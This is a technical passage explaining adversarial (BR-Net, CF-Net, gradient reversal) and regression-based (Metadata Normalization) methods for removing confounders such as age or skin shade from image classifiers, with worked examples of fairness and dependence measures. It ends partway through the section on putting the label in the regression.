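# Removing protected and confounding attributes from image classifiers: adversarial and metadata-based methods and the evidence for them

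## The problem, the two kinds of bias and how success is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as a diagnosis to a brain scan or a species to a photograph of a bird. Nearly all classifiers are now neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. During training, a network learns to use whatever in the images helps it predict the label, including properties its designers never meant it to use. If such a property correlates with the label in the training examples but not in other images, the network will make more mistakes on those images.

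Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, wanted a network to detect HIV from magnetic resonance scans of the brain. Their data came from 223 healthy controls with a mean age of 45 and 122 patients with a mean age of 51. Brains change visibly with age, so an older-looking brain was a usable but misleading sign of infection. A network with ordinary training learned to use this sign and labelled most of the younger patients healthy.

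Age is a *confounder* in that study because it affects both the image and the label, linking them for a reason other than the disease. Fairness research uses a related term, *protected attribute*, for a property of the person or image, such as skin shade or sex, that the classifier should not rely on. Many datasets record such properties as *metadata* alongside the images. *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) mentions skin shade when a network judges sex from a face, the scene when it recognises an action in a video, and the scanner when a medical study pools data from several hospitals.

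One family of methods uses these records during training to remove the attribute's influence, and two papers are central to it. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2021) posted *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* as a preprint in October 2019, last revised it in November 2020, and published it at the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV) in January 2021. Their Bias-Resilient Neural Network (BR-Net) trains a small second network to predict the attribute and trains the main network to make its predictions fail. Metadata Normalization (MDN), which Lu and colleagues published at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) in June 2021, uses regression inside the network to subtract the attribute's influence. The two papers share five authors, so comparisons by other groups matter more.

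### The parts of a classifier

A standard image network has two parts. The *feature extractor* turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the *features*; in the HIV study, it reduced each scan to 4,096 of them. The *classifying head*, usually a couple of simple layers, predicts the label from the features alone. If the features contain no information about age, the prediction can't depend on age either, which is why BR-Net and MDN both work on the features.

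Training adjusts the weights in both parts together. The computer draws a small random set of images, called a *batch* (64 people in the HIV study), compares the network's predictions with the true labels, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with another batch. Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is meant only to lower the average error over the training images.

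The older remedies for confounding are hard to apply to neural networks trained in batches. Statisticians have long handled a confounder such as age by matching, which keeps only patients and controls of similar age, or by regression, which estimates how much of each measurement age explains and subtracts that part. Matching discards images, and networks need many of them. Regression needs fixed measurements, but a network's features change after every batch. Any correction inside the network also has to estimate the link between features and age from a few dozen people at a time.

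### Dataset bias and task bias

Adeli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. In *dataset bias*, the data sample some groups unevenly, although the attribute has no real connection with the label. Their example is classifying sex from the Gender Shades face photographs, where skin shade has no bearing on the right answer. In *task bias*, the attribute and label are really connected, as when HIV speeds up the ageing of the brain, so that some of the features that distinguish a patient's scan also distinguish an older person's.

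The two situations seem to call for different goals. Under dataset bias, the natural goal is to make the features independent of the attribute, which statisticians call marginal independence. If F is the features and c is the attribute, this means p(F | c) = p(F), so learning someone's skin shade would not change the probability of any feature value.

Under task bias, that demand is too strong. In an invented cohort, 60 of 100 patients and 20 of 100 controls are over fifty. If the network learned a feature equal to 1 for every patient and 0 for every control, someone with a 1 would have a 60 percent chance of being over fifty, and someone with a 0 a 20 percent chance. The feature would therefore carry information about age, even if the network computed it from infected tissue alone. Making it independent of age would make the diagnosis less accurate.

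The weaker requirement is conditional independence, p(F | c, y) = p(F | y), where y is the label. Among people with the same diagnosis, the features should carry no information about age. The perfect feature meets this requirement because it is constant among patients and among controls. Zhao and colleagues adopted this goal for CF-Net, their later version of BR-Net, and *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) starts from the same condition.

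The two kinds of bias do not pair neatly with the two goals. Uneven sampling can itself create a link between attribute and label in the training images, and enforcing full independence then removes label information, just as it does under task bias. The HIV cohort is also a mixed case, because the gap in mean age depends partly on whom the researchers recruited. If attribute and label are unrelated in the training data, however, features that are independent of the attribute within each label are also independent of it overall, so nothing is lost by aiming for conditional independence.

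*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) bases the choice between independence overall and independence within each label on the direction of cause. It considers predictors whose output would stay the same if only the attribute were different. If the label causes the input, as a disease changes a brain, such a predictor must be independent of the attribute within each label. If the input causes the label, as a product review's text determines how many readers vote it helpful, and a common cause links label and attribute, the predictor must be independent of the attribute overall. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may fail to remove the dependence or may discard more information than necessary. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it concerns distributions over many people,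 and a predictor can satisfy it while still reacting to the attribute in an individual case. By this causal reasoning, most medical images call for independence within each label, whether the link between label and attribute comes from biology or from recruitment.

Someone still has to decide which causal explanation fits the data. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use "dataset bias" more broadly than Adeli and colleagues do, and describe three mechanisms. The disease may look different across groups, for instance because one region refers patients for ultrasound at a later stage. It may be more common in one group, for instance because of poor access to healthcare. The labels may also be less accurate for one group, for instance because the software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports handles one language badly. *No Fair Lunch* (2023)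 concludes that no mitigation method or metric can work for every mechanism. BR-Net and MDN have to be judged with that limit in mind, since each relies on an assumption about which link is unwanted.

### Accuracy, and why a higher score can mean a worse model

Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one class is larger than the other. A program that called all 345 people in the HIV study healthy would be right for 223 of them, or 65 percent. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on each class. The program's accuracy is 100 percent on controls and 0 percent on patients, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as guessing at random.

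Balancing the classes does nothing about the attribute. Suppose two classifiers examine the invented cohort of 200, and only one of them uses age as a clue:

| Group | People | Correct, using age | Correct, ignoring age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over fifty | 60 | 54 (90%) | 45 (75%) |
| Patients under fifty | 40 | 20 (50%) | 30 (75%) |
| Controls over fifty | 20 | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |
| Controls under fifty | 80 | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) |
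| Everyone | 200 | 156 (78%) | 150 (75%) |

The classifier that uses age scores three points higher on both accuracy and balanced accuracy, but only because 140 of the 200 people are older patients or younger controls, for whom age suggests the correct label. With fifty people in each of the four combinations of age and diagnosis, its accuracy would fall to 70 percent, while the other classifier's would stay at 75.

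*Worst-group accuracy* exposes the problem without a new cohort. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms one group for each combination of label and attribute and reports the lowest accuracy among them, which in the table is 50 percent against 75. The paper tested a standard network on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly the matching one. The network reached 97.3 percent accuracy on average and 60.0 percent on its worst group. But the measure can rest on very few images (one older control in the table moves that group's score by five points), and it covers only the groups that somebody thought to define. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the performance of one existing method,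 PDE, dropped by about 34.7 percent when the make-up of the minority group changed.

A dataset's designer can sometimes calculate the highest accuracy a classifier could reach without using the unwanted attribute. Lu and colleagues generated images of two classes in which the true signal is the brightness of certain blobs, drawn from the range 1 to 4 for one class and 3 to 6 for the other. A third of each class falls in the overlap, where a classifier using only this signal can do no better than guess. It will therefore get a sixth of all images wrong, which limits its accuracy to 83.33 percent. The brightness of another blob represents the unwanted attribute and follows the same ranges. If the two brightnesses vary separately within each class, a classifier that uses both could reach about 94 percent. A score reliably above 83.33 percent on such images is therefore evidence that the classifier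 uses the unwanted attribute.

With real photographs, the usual solution is to balance the test set. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) took a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes and turned some of them grey, so that five classes were 95 percent colour and the other five 95 percent grey. A network trained on this mixture scored 89.0 percent on a test set entirely in colour, while a network trained only on grey pictures scored 93.0 percent on the same test. If the test set had been skewed like the training set, relying on colour would have raised the first network's score instead of lowering it. In medicine, where researchers can't alter a patient's age as they can a picture's colour, Zhao and colleagues scored each model on the full cohort and again on an age-matched part of it, and took the difference as an indication of how confounded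 the model was.

More generally, Jones and Glocker prove that if test data follow the same distribution as training data, a method cannot both remove attribute information that standard training would have used and keep all the information that helps predict the label. We should therefore expect a method that works to lower accuracy on a biased test set, but a method that merely damages the network would also lower it.

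### Fairness measures

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined the criteria that most later papers report. A classifier satisfies *equalised odds* if its predictions are independent of the attribute among people with the same true label. With two possible labels, this means that the true positive rate (the share of patients it detects) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy people it wrongly flags) must each be the same across groups. *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates, and the *equality-of-opportunity gap* is the difference between them. The classifier that uses age detects 90 percent of older patients and 50 percent of younger ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. It also flags 50 percent of healthy older people and 10 percent of healthy younger people, so it fails equalised odds on both rates. When the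 groups are six skin shades instead of two age groups, there are many differences, and a study has to choose whether to report their average or the largest.

An older criterion, *demographic parity*, requires the classifier to give a positive answer equally often in every group. Hardt and colleagues object that this rules out a perfect predictor whenever the label and the attribute are correlated. In the invented cohort, 75 percent of the older people and 33 percent of the younger people have the disease, so a perfect diagnosis would violate parity. A classifier can also satisfy parity by selecting the same proportion of each group, even if it selects the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other.

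The head computes its predictions from the features alone, so features that are independent of the attribute overall guarantee demographic parity, and features that are independent of it within each label guarantee equalised odds. But predictions can meet either criterion even when the features still contain a lot of information about the attribute, so the papers measure the features separately.

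### Measures of dependence

Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relations. For example, if three people aged 40, 50 and 60 have feature values of 1, 0 and 1, the correlation between feature and age is zero. The values also meet the *mean independence* condition that matters for BR-Net, because the average age is 50 whether the feature is 1 or 0. Yet the feature still separates the 50-year-old from the other two.

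*Distance correlation*, introduced by Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, does detect this link. *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010) describes the calculation in simple terms. It starts with two tables, one containing the distance in age between every pair of people and the other the distance in the feature. It shifts each table so that all its rows and columns average zero, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and averages the products. For the three people, with age in decades, this average is 8/81. Multiplying each table by itself in the same way gives two further averages, 40/81 for age and 16/81 for the feature. Dividing 8/81 by the square root of their product gives the squared distance correlation, dcor², which lies between 0 and 1 and is about 0.32 here.

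In a whole population, dcor² is 0 only if the two variables are independent, and it works for thousands of features at once. In a finite sample it cannot go below zero, so chance alone tends to make it slightly positive. Some papers report dcor without the square, which makes the same dependence look larger. For example, a dcor of 0.2 is a dcor² of 0.04.

*Mutual information* (MI) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If half the people are over fifty and a two-valued feature always matches their age group, MI is 1 bit. If the feature matches 75 percent of the time, MI is 0.19 bits, and if it matches half the time, MI is zero. MI is also zero only when the variables are independent. But for long lists of features, researchers have to estimate it, and the result depends on the method they use.

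Under task bias, neither measure should reach zero across a whole cohort. The perfect diagnostic feature from the invented cohort has a dcor² of 0.17 with age group, entirely because patients and controls differ in age. Among patients alone or controls alone, its dcor² is zero.

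## How an adversarial head removes an attribute from a network

BR-Net trains a second network to predict the attribute and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. This idea comes from *domain adaptation*, a related problem in which the labelled training images come from one source and the images of interest from another. For instance, a computer can generate half a million labelled pictures of house numbers, but a classifier trained on them does less well on photographs of real ones.

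The method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) is based on an existing theoretical bound on a classifier's error on the new source. Roughly, if the features don't reveal an image's source, a classifier that does well on the old images should also do well on the new ones, provided that some single classifier can handle both.

### Gradient reversal

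Ganin and colleagues attached a *domain classifier* to an ordinary image network. It takes the same features as the classifying head but predicts which source the image came from. If L_y is the average error on the labels and L_d the average error of the domain classifier, the objective is

E = L_y − λ L_d

Training adjusts the feature extractor and the classifying head to minimize E, and the domain classifier to maximize it. The domain classifier can increase E only by reducing its own error. The extractor therefore has two goals, to lower the classifying head's error and to raise the domain classifier's error, and the number λ sets the weight of the second.

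Standard training takes the direction of each change from the *gradient*, the rate at which the error would change if a weight grew. For a weight θ in the extractor, the rule here is

θ ← θ − η (∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

where η is the size of the step. The minus sign before λ is the only departure from ordinary training. Suppose that raising θ would lower the domain classifier's error at a rate of 0.2, so that ∂L_d/∂θ is −0.2. A network meant to recognise the source would raise θ. With the sign reversed, this part of the update lowers it.

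The sign change comes from a *gradient reversal layer* between the features and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −1 on their way back to the extractor. An earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplied them by −λ. Everything else is standard software, and one backward pass updates all three parts.

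Early in training the domain classifier has learned almost nothing, so its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raised λ gradually, using λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the share of training completed. λ is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applied only to the extractor and did not scale down the domain classifier's own updates.

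To remove an attribute instead of a source, the designer replaces the domain classifier with an adversarial head that predicts the attribute. In domain adaptation, the new images are available during training but have no labels. In debiasing, every training image has its label, but the images on which the classifier will later have to work are unavailable, and the designer knows only which attribute is unwanted.

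### Confusion and mutual information

A reversed gradient rewards the extractor whenever the head is wrong, even if it is wrong in a consistent way. The head's error is the cross-entropy, −log q_c, where q_c is the probability it gives to the true attribute value c. With two equally common values, a head that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 0.5, and its error is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A head that gives the true value a probability of only 0.01 has an error of 4.6. The extractor is rewarded much more for this second result, even though the features still contain the attribute and anyone could recover it by swapping the head's answers. With further training, the head learns to swap them itself, and the extractor has to start again.

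Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, avoided this by training the extractor to make the head undecided. Their *uniform-confusion loss* is

L_conf = −(1/K) Σ_k log q_k

where K is the number of attribute values. The true value doesn't appear in the formula. With two values, the loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the head gives each a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.20, whichever of the two is correct.

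A head that gets no information from the features should predict equal probabilities only if the attribute's values are equally common. In a dataset with nine men for every woman, it should assign "man" a probability of 90 percent. Alvi and colleagues corrected for this imbalance by weighting the errors on each class by the inverse of its frequency.

The confusion loss conflicts with the head's own cross-entropy, so one step can't minimise both. Alvi and colleagues therefore alternated between training the heads on the current features until they stopped improving and updating the rest of the network to minimise L_p + α L_conf. Here L_p is the error on the main task, L_conf is the confusion loss averaged over the heads, with one head for each unwanted attribute, and α was 0.1.

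Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, started from the mutual information between the features F and the attribute b. They wanted to minimise

L_c + λ I(b; F), where I(b; F) = H(b) − H(b | F)

Here L_c is the classification loss, H(b) is the uncertainty about the attribute without the features, and H(b | F) is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. H(b) depends only on the data, so training has to raise H(b | F). Computing that quantity exactly requires the true probability of each attribute value given the features, which is unknown, so Kim and colleagues used the head's probabilities in its place. Their full objective, averaged over images, is

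L_c + λ Σ_k q_k log q_k − μ L_b

where L_b is the head's cross-entropy. The middle term is −0.33 when the head answers 0.9 and 0.1, and −0.69 when it answers 0.5 and 0.5, so minimising it makes the head less certain. The head's weights stay fixed for that step. The last term, with weight μ, is the same contest as in gradient reversal. The extractor therefore has to make the head both uncertain and wrong.

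The substitution works only if the head is close to the best possible predictor. A badly trained head may give even odds whatever the features contain, and the middle term is then already at its minimum even though the extractor has removed nothing. The head's failure is therefore evidence of removal only if a better head would also have failed. Kim and colleagues state that the head must be close to optimal, and every method with an adversarial head depends on a similar condition.

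### Why squared error fails for a continuous attribute

The confusion and mutual-information losses both need a probability for every attribute value, which suits sex or ancestry better than age in years. For a continuous attribute, the head usually outputs a single number, and the obvious measure of its error over M images is the mean squared error,

L_sq = (1/M) Σ_i (b_i − b̂_i)²

where b_i is the true value for image i and b̂_i the prediction. An adversarial method would train the head to lower this error and the extractor to raise it.

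Suppose three people have attribute values 1, 2 and 3, and the head predicts them exactly. The mean squared error is 0 and the correlation between truth and prediction is 1. By changing some feature by the same amount for every image, the extractor can add 100 to every prediction. The error, which the extractor is trained to increase, rises to 10,000, but the correlation is still 1, and subtracting 100 recovers every value. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* calls the objective ill-posed because the extractor can increase the error without limit and without removing any information about the attribute.

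The trouble arises because training alternates between the two networks. If the head could retrain fully after each change to the features, it would never do worse than predicting the average, 2, for everyone, which gives an error of 2/3. If even the best head could do no better than that, the average attribute value would be the same whatever the features. In practice, the head takes only a small step before the extractor shifts the features again, and this can continue indefinitely. Adeli and colleagues observed such oscillation when they tried squared error, so they left squared error out of their comparison on faces.

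### BR-Net's three networks and three updates

BR-Net keeps the arrangement of Ganin and colleagues but replaces the adversarial loss with a squared correlation. It has a feature extractor, a classifying head and an adversarial head, with weights θ_fe, θ_c and θ_bp. The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy,

L_c = −Σ_i Σ_m y_im log ŷ_im

where y_im is 1 if image i belongs to class m and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_im is the predicted probability of that class. The loss for the adversarial head is

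L_bp = −Σ_κ corr²(b_κ, b̂_κ)

where b_κ lists the true values of the κ-th attribute and b̂_κ the head's predictions. The correlation is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, divided by both standard deviations. Adding 100 to every prediction, or multiplying every prediction by ten, leaves it unchanged. Squaring it also deals with a head that is consistently wrong. Predictions of 3, 2 and 1 for true values of 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of −1, but the square is 1, so the extractor gains nothing by reversing the order.

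The complete objective is

min over θ_fe, θ_c; max over θ_bp: L_c − λ L_bp

Since L_bp is minus the sum of the squared correlations, L_c − λL_bp equals L_c + λ Σ corr². The adversarial head raises the squared correlations and the extractor lowers them. Each one lies between 0 and 1, so neither network can make it grow without limit.

Each iteration makes three updates:

1. The classification loss L_c updates the extractor and the classifying head, as in standard training.
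2. With the extractor fixed, the adversarial head changes its weights to increase the squared correlation.
3. With the adversarial head fixed, the extractor changes its weights to decrease the squared correlation.

BR-Net doesn't need a gradient reversal layer because the extractor's adversarial step is separate. In the HIV study, the adversarial head took in the 4,096 features and had one hidden layer of 128 units with a nonlinear activation, tanh. Correlation measures only the linear relation between the head's prediction and age, but the prediction can be a nonlinear function of the features, so the penalty also covers nonlinear relations between features and age. If the head could compute any function, zero correlation would imply mean independence.

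The loss treats an attribute as a number. This is natural for age and acceptable for skin shade, which *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* codes from 1 to 6. An attribute with no natural order, such as the hospital, would need a separate yes-or-no variable for each value, which the sum in L_bp allows. The loss also divides by the standard deviation of the head's predictions, which is zero if the head predicts the same value for everyone, so BR-Net adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

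### Chance correlation in a batch

BR-Net has to compute its loss over a batch because correlation, unlike squared error, is not defined for a single image. In a small batch, even unrelated variables correlate by chance.

The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Distribution under null hypothesis* gives the exact distribution for normally distributed noise. With one predictor and M observations, the squared correlation of unrelated variables follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (M − 2)/2. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the expected squared correlation is

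(1/2) / ((M − 1)/2) = 1/(M − 1)

Geometrically, subtracting the mean from M numbers leaves a list that can vary in only M − 1 independent directions. The squared correlation measures how much of one list lies along the other. If the lists are unrelated, each direction gets an equal share on average, which is 1/(M − 1).

The expected value is 1/31, or about 0.03, at batch size 32 and about 0.016 at 64. A training curve that levels off at 0.03 with batches of 32 is therefore not a sign that the features still contain information about the attribute. Individual batches vary a lot. At batch size 32, about one in twenty has a squared correlation above 0.12 even if the features contain nothing about the attribute. Training still adjusts the extractor's weights to remove these chance correlations. The adjustments differ in direction from batch to batch, so they should largely cancel out, but they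 add noise to the training, and a larger λ increases that noise.

The calculation assumes that the head was not fitted to the batch it is predicting. With 4,096 features and 64 people, even a linear head could reproduce every age in a batch exactly, whether or not the features were related to age. Small steps over many batches prevent this. Still, if the second and third updates use the same batch, the correlation that the extractor has to reduce will tend to be somewhat above 1/(M − 1).

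### Training the adversarial head on one class

Under task bias, an adversarial head trained on all participants would penalise the network for encoding the diagnosis itself. In the invented cohort, the perfect diagnostic feature has a squared correlation of 0.17 with age group. BR-Net would penalise this correlation, and reducing it would make the classifier less accurate.

CF-Net avoids this by training the adversarial head only on images with a chosen label value, while the classifying head still learns from the full dataset. Among controls, the perfect diagnostic feature is constant, so it can't help predict age and the penalty doesn't remove it. A feature that reflects normal ageing still varies among controls, so the extractor has to remove it. Zhao and colleagues chose controls over patients because HIV speeds up the ageing of the brain, so a head trained on patients would have learned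 a mixture of normal ageing and disease.

CF-Net draws a separate batch of controls for the adversarial updates. An ordinary batch of 64, with the two groups equally common, would contain only about 32 controls from whom to estimate the correlation, and the value expected by chance would double.

The choice of class for training the head is less obvious when neither class is the "normal" state. In a second study, the network had to tell boys from girls by their brain scans, with pubertal development as the confounder. The boys covered the whole range of development scores, while few of the girls had low ones. The head could have trained on either sex, but training it on boys gave more even results. In a third study, the network estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands, with sex as the confounder. Bone age is continuous, so there was no class to select. Zhao and colleagues instead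 drew 1,000 images of boys and 1,000 of girls from each ten-month band between 75 and 175 months, repeating images where necessary. Sex and bone age were unrelated in the resulting set of 20,000, so the head could train on all of it without penalising the network for learning bone age.

CF-Net's stated goal is conditional independence for every label value, but training the head on controls enforces this only for controls. The features may still reflect age among patients, and the loss would not measure this. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* allows for training a head within each class, but the HIV experiments used only controls. The method also requires the groups to overlap in age. Zhao and colleagues note that if every patient were older than every control, no method could be guaranteed to separate age from disease using the data alone.

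### Whether full independence is too strict

CF-Net restricts the head because age and disease have a real biological link. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues argue in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) that full independence is the wrong target even when the link is an accident of data collection. Suppose that most dogs in the training photographs have dark fur and most cats have light fur, although fur colour and species are unrelated in the world at large. If a classifier ignored fur colour and recognised every animal correctly, most of the animals it labelled "dog" would still be dark, because most of the dogs are dark. Its output would therefore be statistically dependent on fur colour in the training set, and a loss that demands independence would penalise it.

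They prove this for the case in which all relations are linear. Let S be the true signal, with variance v. The label is L = zS, and the unwanted attribute is B = aS + noise, where a measures how strongly the training set links the two. A perfect classifier recovers S and outputs L. The covariance between its output and the attribute is

cov(L, B) = z a v

which is zero only if the dataset is unbiased (a = 0) or there is nothing to learn. Once the label is known, the only part of B left unexplained is the noise, which has no relation to the classifier's output. The perfect classifier therefore satisfies conditional independence but not full independence.

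The data fix a and v, so a penalty on this covariance can only change the classifier. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the penalty will weaken the link between the prediction and the signal. In the linear case, the classifier can also lower the penalty by subtracting a multiple of B from the signal. Its output is then uncorrelated with fur colour in the training set, but only because it now treats dark fur as evidence against "dog", whereas the perfect classifier ignored fur colour.

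The proof shows that a conditional loss doesn't penalise the best classifier, but not that minimising the loss will lead to that classifier, since poor classifiers can satisfy the condition too. For example, if every dog in the training set is dark and every cat is light, fur colour is constant within each species, so any classifier meets the condition, including one that uses only fur colour.

To turn the condition into a loss, Reimers and colleagues adapted three measures of dependence:

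- **Conditional mutual information**, I(F; B | L), with the probabilities estimated from the images in each batch.
- **A conditional version of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion**, which, like distance correlation, compares tables of how similar each pair of images is. The loss is tr(G_F S_L G_B S_L), where G_F and G_B are the centred tables for features and attribute, S_L adjusts for the label, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.
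- **A maximum partial correlation**, max over f and g of PC(f(F), g(B) | L), where f and g are small neural networks and PC is the correlation that remains after subtracting what the label explains.

The third of these extends BR-Net, whose criterion has f but not g. Reimers and colleagues point out that BR-Net's correlation can be zero even when features and attribute are dependent. In the earlier example, people aged 40, 50 and 60 have feature values of 1, 0 and 1. If g replaces each age with its squared distance from 50, the ages become 100, 0 and 100, and the correlation rises from zero to 1.

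Partial correlation uses images of every class, whereas CF-Net's head uses images of only one. However, Reimers and colleagues found conditional measures less stable to estimate than unconditional ones. Their argument assumes that the attribute is unconnected to the label where the classifier will be used. They give workplace absence as a case where this assumption fails, because sex affects absence through pregnancy. Their comparison uses only the unconditional form of BR-Net.

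With either target, removing an attribute can also remove information the task needs. Wang and colleagues describe a bank that assesses loan applications without regard to sex. An applicant's employment history lists "nurse", which suggests a woman but also matters for the loan. Features that reveal nothing about sex can't keep the applicant's occupation, so removing the attribute makes the assessment worse. Conditioning on the label doesn't fully solve this, because among people who would repay their loans, a nurse is still more likely to be a woman.

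### Practical costs

Zhao and colleagues tested CF-Net with only one confounder at a time. They say that handling several would require either one head with several outputs or a separate head for each confounder. If the right group of images differs between confounders, each head needs its own group. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to treat confounders that interact, such as age and sex affecting the brain together. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025), which proposes a rival method, says that adversarial approaches are difficult to scale to multiple confounders.

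Training is also harder to control. In standard training, a falling error is a sign of progress, but here a rise in the adversarial head's error may mean either that the extractor has removed the attribute or that the head has not kept up with changes in the extractor. In work on synthetic speech, *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) describes how, with gradient reversal, one unusual example can also produce a very large gradient and destabilise learning, and it describes capping the gradient as a remedy. Squared correlation limits the size of the loss, but training still alternates between updating the head and the extractor.

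If the weight λ is too small, the attribute stays in the features, and if it is too large, the features lose information about the label. Zhao and colleagues used λ = 1 for CF-Net, and Alvi and colleagues gave their confusion loss a weight of 0.1, but such values don't transfer between methods because the losses have different scales. The same λ gives a different balance even between the two versions of BR-Net, because one paper sums L_c over images and the other averages it.

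The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out images. If those images have the same bias as the training set, this favours a λ of zero, since using the attribute raises accuracy. Ganin and colleagues partly solved this problem for domain adaptation. In small experiments on product reviews, they used the trained classifier to label reviews from the new source, trained a second classifier on those labels, and tested it on held-out reviews from the old source. They skipped this search in their image experiments because it would have taken too much computing. The method also requires examples from the new source, and debiasing usually has none, so the held-out set has to be balanced or matched on the attribute instead.

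These difficulties have led some researchers to drop the adversarial head. Two of the three losses of Reimers and colleagues need no second network. *DISCO* (2025) also needs none, because it directly penalises distance correlation conditional on the label, and it has fewer settings to choose.

All the adversarial methods need attribute labels during training, but labels for different attributes can sometimes come from different images, and some can be computed instead of assigned by people. Alvi and colleagues took age and sex from photographs of film actors, ancestry from a second collection and head pose from a third, and trained each head on the collection with the relevant labels. To remove colour, Kim and colleagues computed the labels from the images themselves by shrinking each one and rounding its colours to eight levels. After training, none of the methods needs the attribute or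 the adversarial head. The extractor and classifying head need only the image, so a hospital could run CF-Net on a scan without knowing the patient's age.

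## How a regression layer removes recorded metadata from a network

Metadata Normalization adds a layer to the network instead of an adversarial head. The layer predicts each feature from the metadata by linear regression, subtracts the prediction and passes on what is left. Statisticians call this *regressing out* a variable.

### Regressing age out of brain scans

Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, describe the usual procedure. Suppose m lists one measurement for everyone in a study, such as the amount of grey matter at one point in the brain, and z lists their ages minus the average age. The model is m = wz + e, where e is the part that age doesn't explain. Least squares picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors,

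ŵ = zᵀm / zᵀz

where zᵀm means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The corrected measurement is m − ŵz. Chyzhyk and colleagues estimate ŵ from the training data only, then correct the test data with the same ŵ and each test person's own age. Estimating it from both sets together would let the test data influence the model, which can bias the measured accuracy.

Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011), in *Age Correction in Dementia*, applied this to scans of 80 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 79 healthy people. Grey matter shrinks with age as well as with the disease. Without the correction, a classifier labelled 83.0 percent of people correctly, and the patients it missed were younger on average than the healthy people it mistook for patients. Dukart and colleagues fitted a line to grey matter against age at each point in the brain, using only the healthy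 people, and subtracted the estimated effect of age from everyone's scan. Accuracy rose to 85.0 percent, and the misclassified patients and controls no longer differed significantly in age. When they fitted the lines on different people from those whose scans they corrected, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 82.4 to 84.3 percent.

Accuracy could rise because the two groups had almost the same average age, 75.7 and 75.8 years. Age added noise in this study and, unlike in the HIV cohort, was little help in predicting the diagnosis.

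The method works on brain scans because software first aligns them to a template, so a given coordinate is roughly the same place in every brain. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may show a cheek in one and a wall in another. Even with aligned scans, correcting the input may not be enough. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* regressed pubertal development out of children's brain scans before training, but the network's features were no less dependent on it than with no correction.

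### The MDN layer

MDN applies the regression to the network's features instead, and repeats it as they change during training. Let f list the values of one feature for N images, and let X be a table with a row for each image and a column for each metadata variable. Lu and colleagues write

f = Xβ + r

where β contains one coefficient per variable and r, the *residual*, is the part of the feature that the metadata don't explain. The least-squares solution and the residual are

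β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf

r = f − Xβ = (I − P)f, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Geometrically, f is a point in a space with one dimension per image. P projects f onto the nearest linear combination of the metadata columns, and the residual is perpendicular to every column.

Suppose four images come from two hospitals, with metadata x = (−1, −1, 1, 1) marking the hospital and feature values f = (1, 3, 5, 7). Since xᵀx = 4 and xᵀf = −1 − 3 + 5 + 7 = 8, the regression coefficient is β = 8/4 = 2. The layer subtracts 2x = (−2, −2, 2, 2) from f, which leaves the residual r = (3, 5, 3, 5). The feature averaged 2 at the first hospital and 6 at the second, while the residual averages 4 at both. The two images from each hospital still differ by 2.

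This works without an intercept (a column of ones in X) because x averages zero. If the hospitals were coded 0 and 1, β would be 6 and the residual (1, 3, −1, 1), which still averages 2 at one hospital and 0 at the other. Adding the intercept fixes this.

The layer multiplies the features by the matrix I − P, so gradients pass through it as they do through any other layer. If a change in the network's weights adds a multiple of x to the feature, the residual stays the same, so the network gains nothing by encoding the metadata in this way. MDN therefore doesn't need to train two networks against each other, as BR-Net does, or a weight λ to balance them. The layer has no weights to train. It can follow the early convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, as well as the later layers, and each feature has its own regression coefficients.

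### Putting the label in the regression

If the label and the metadata are correlated, subtracting everything the metadata explain from a feature also removes some of its information about the label. In the table below, six images each have metadata x, a label y and a feature f that equals y.

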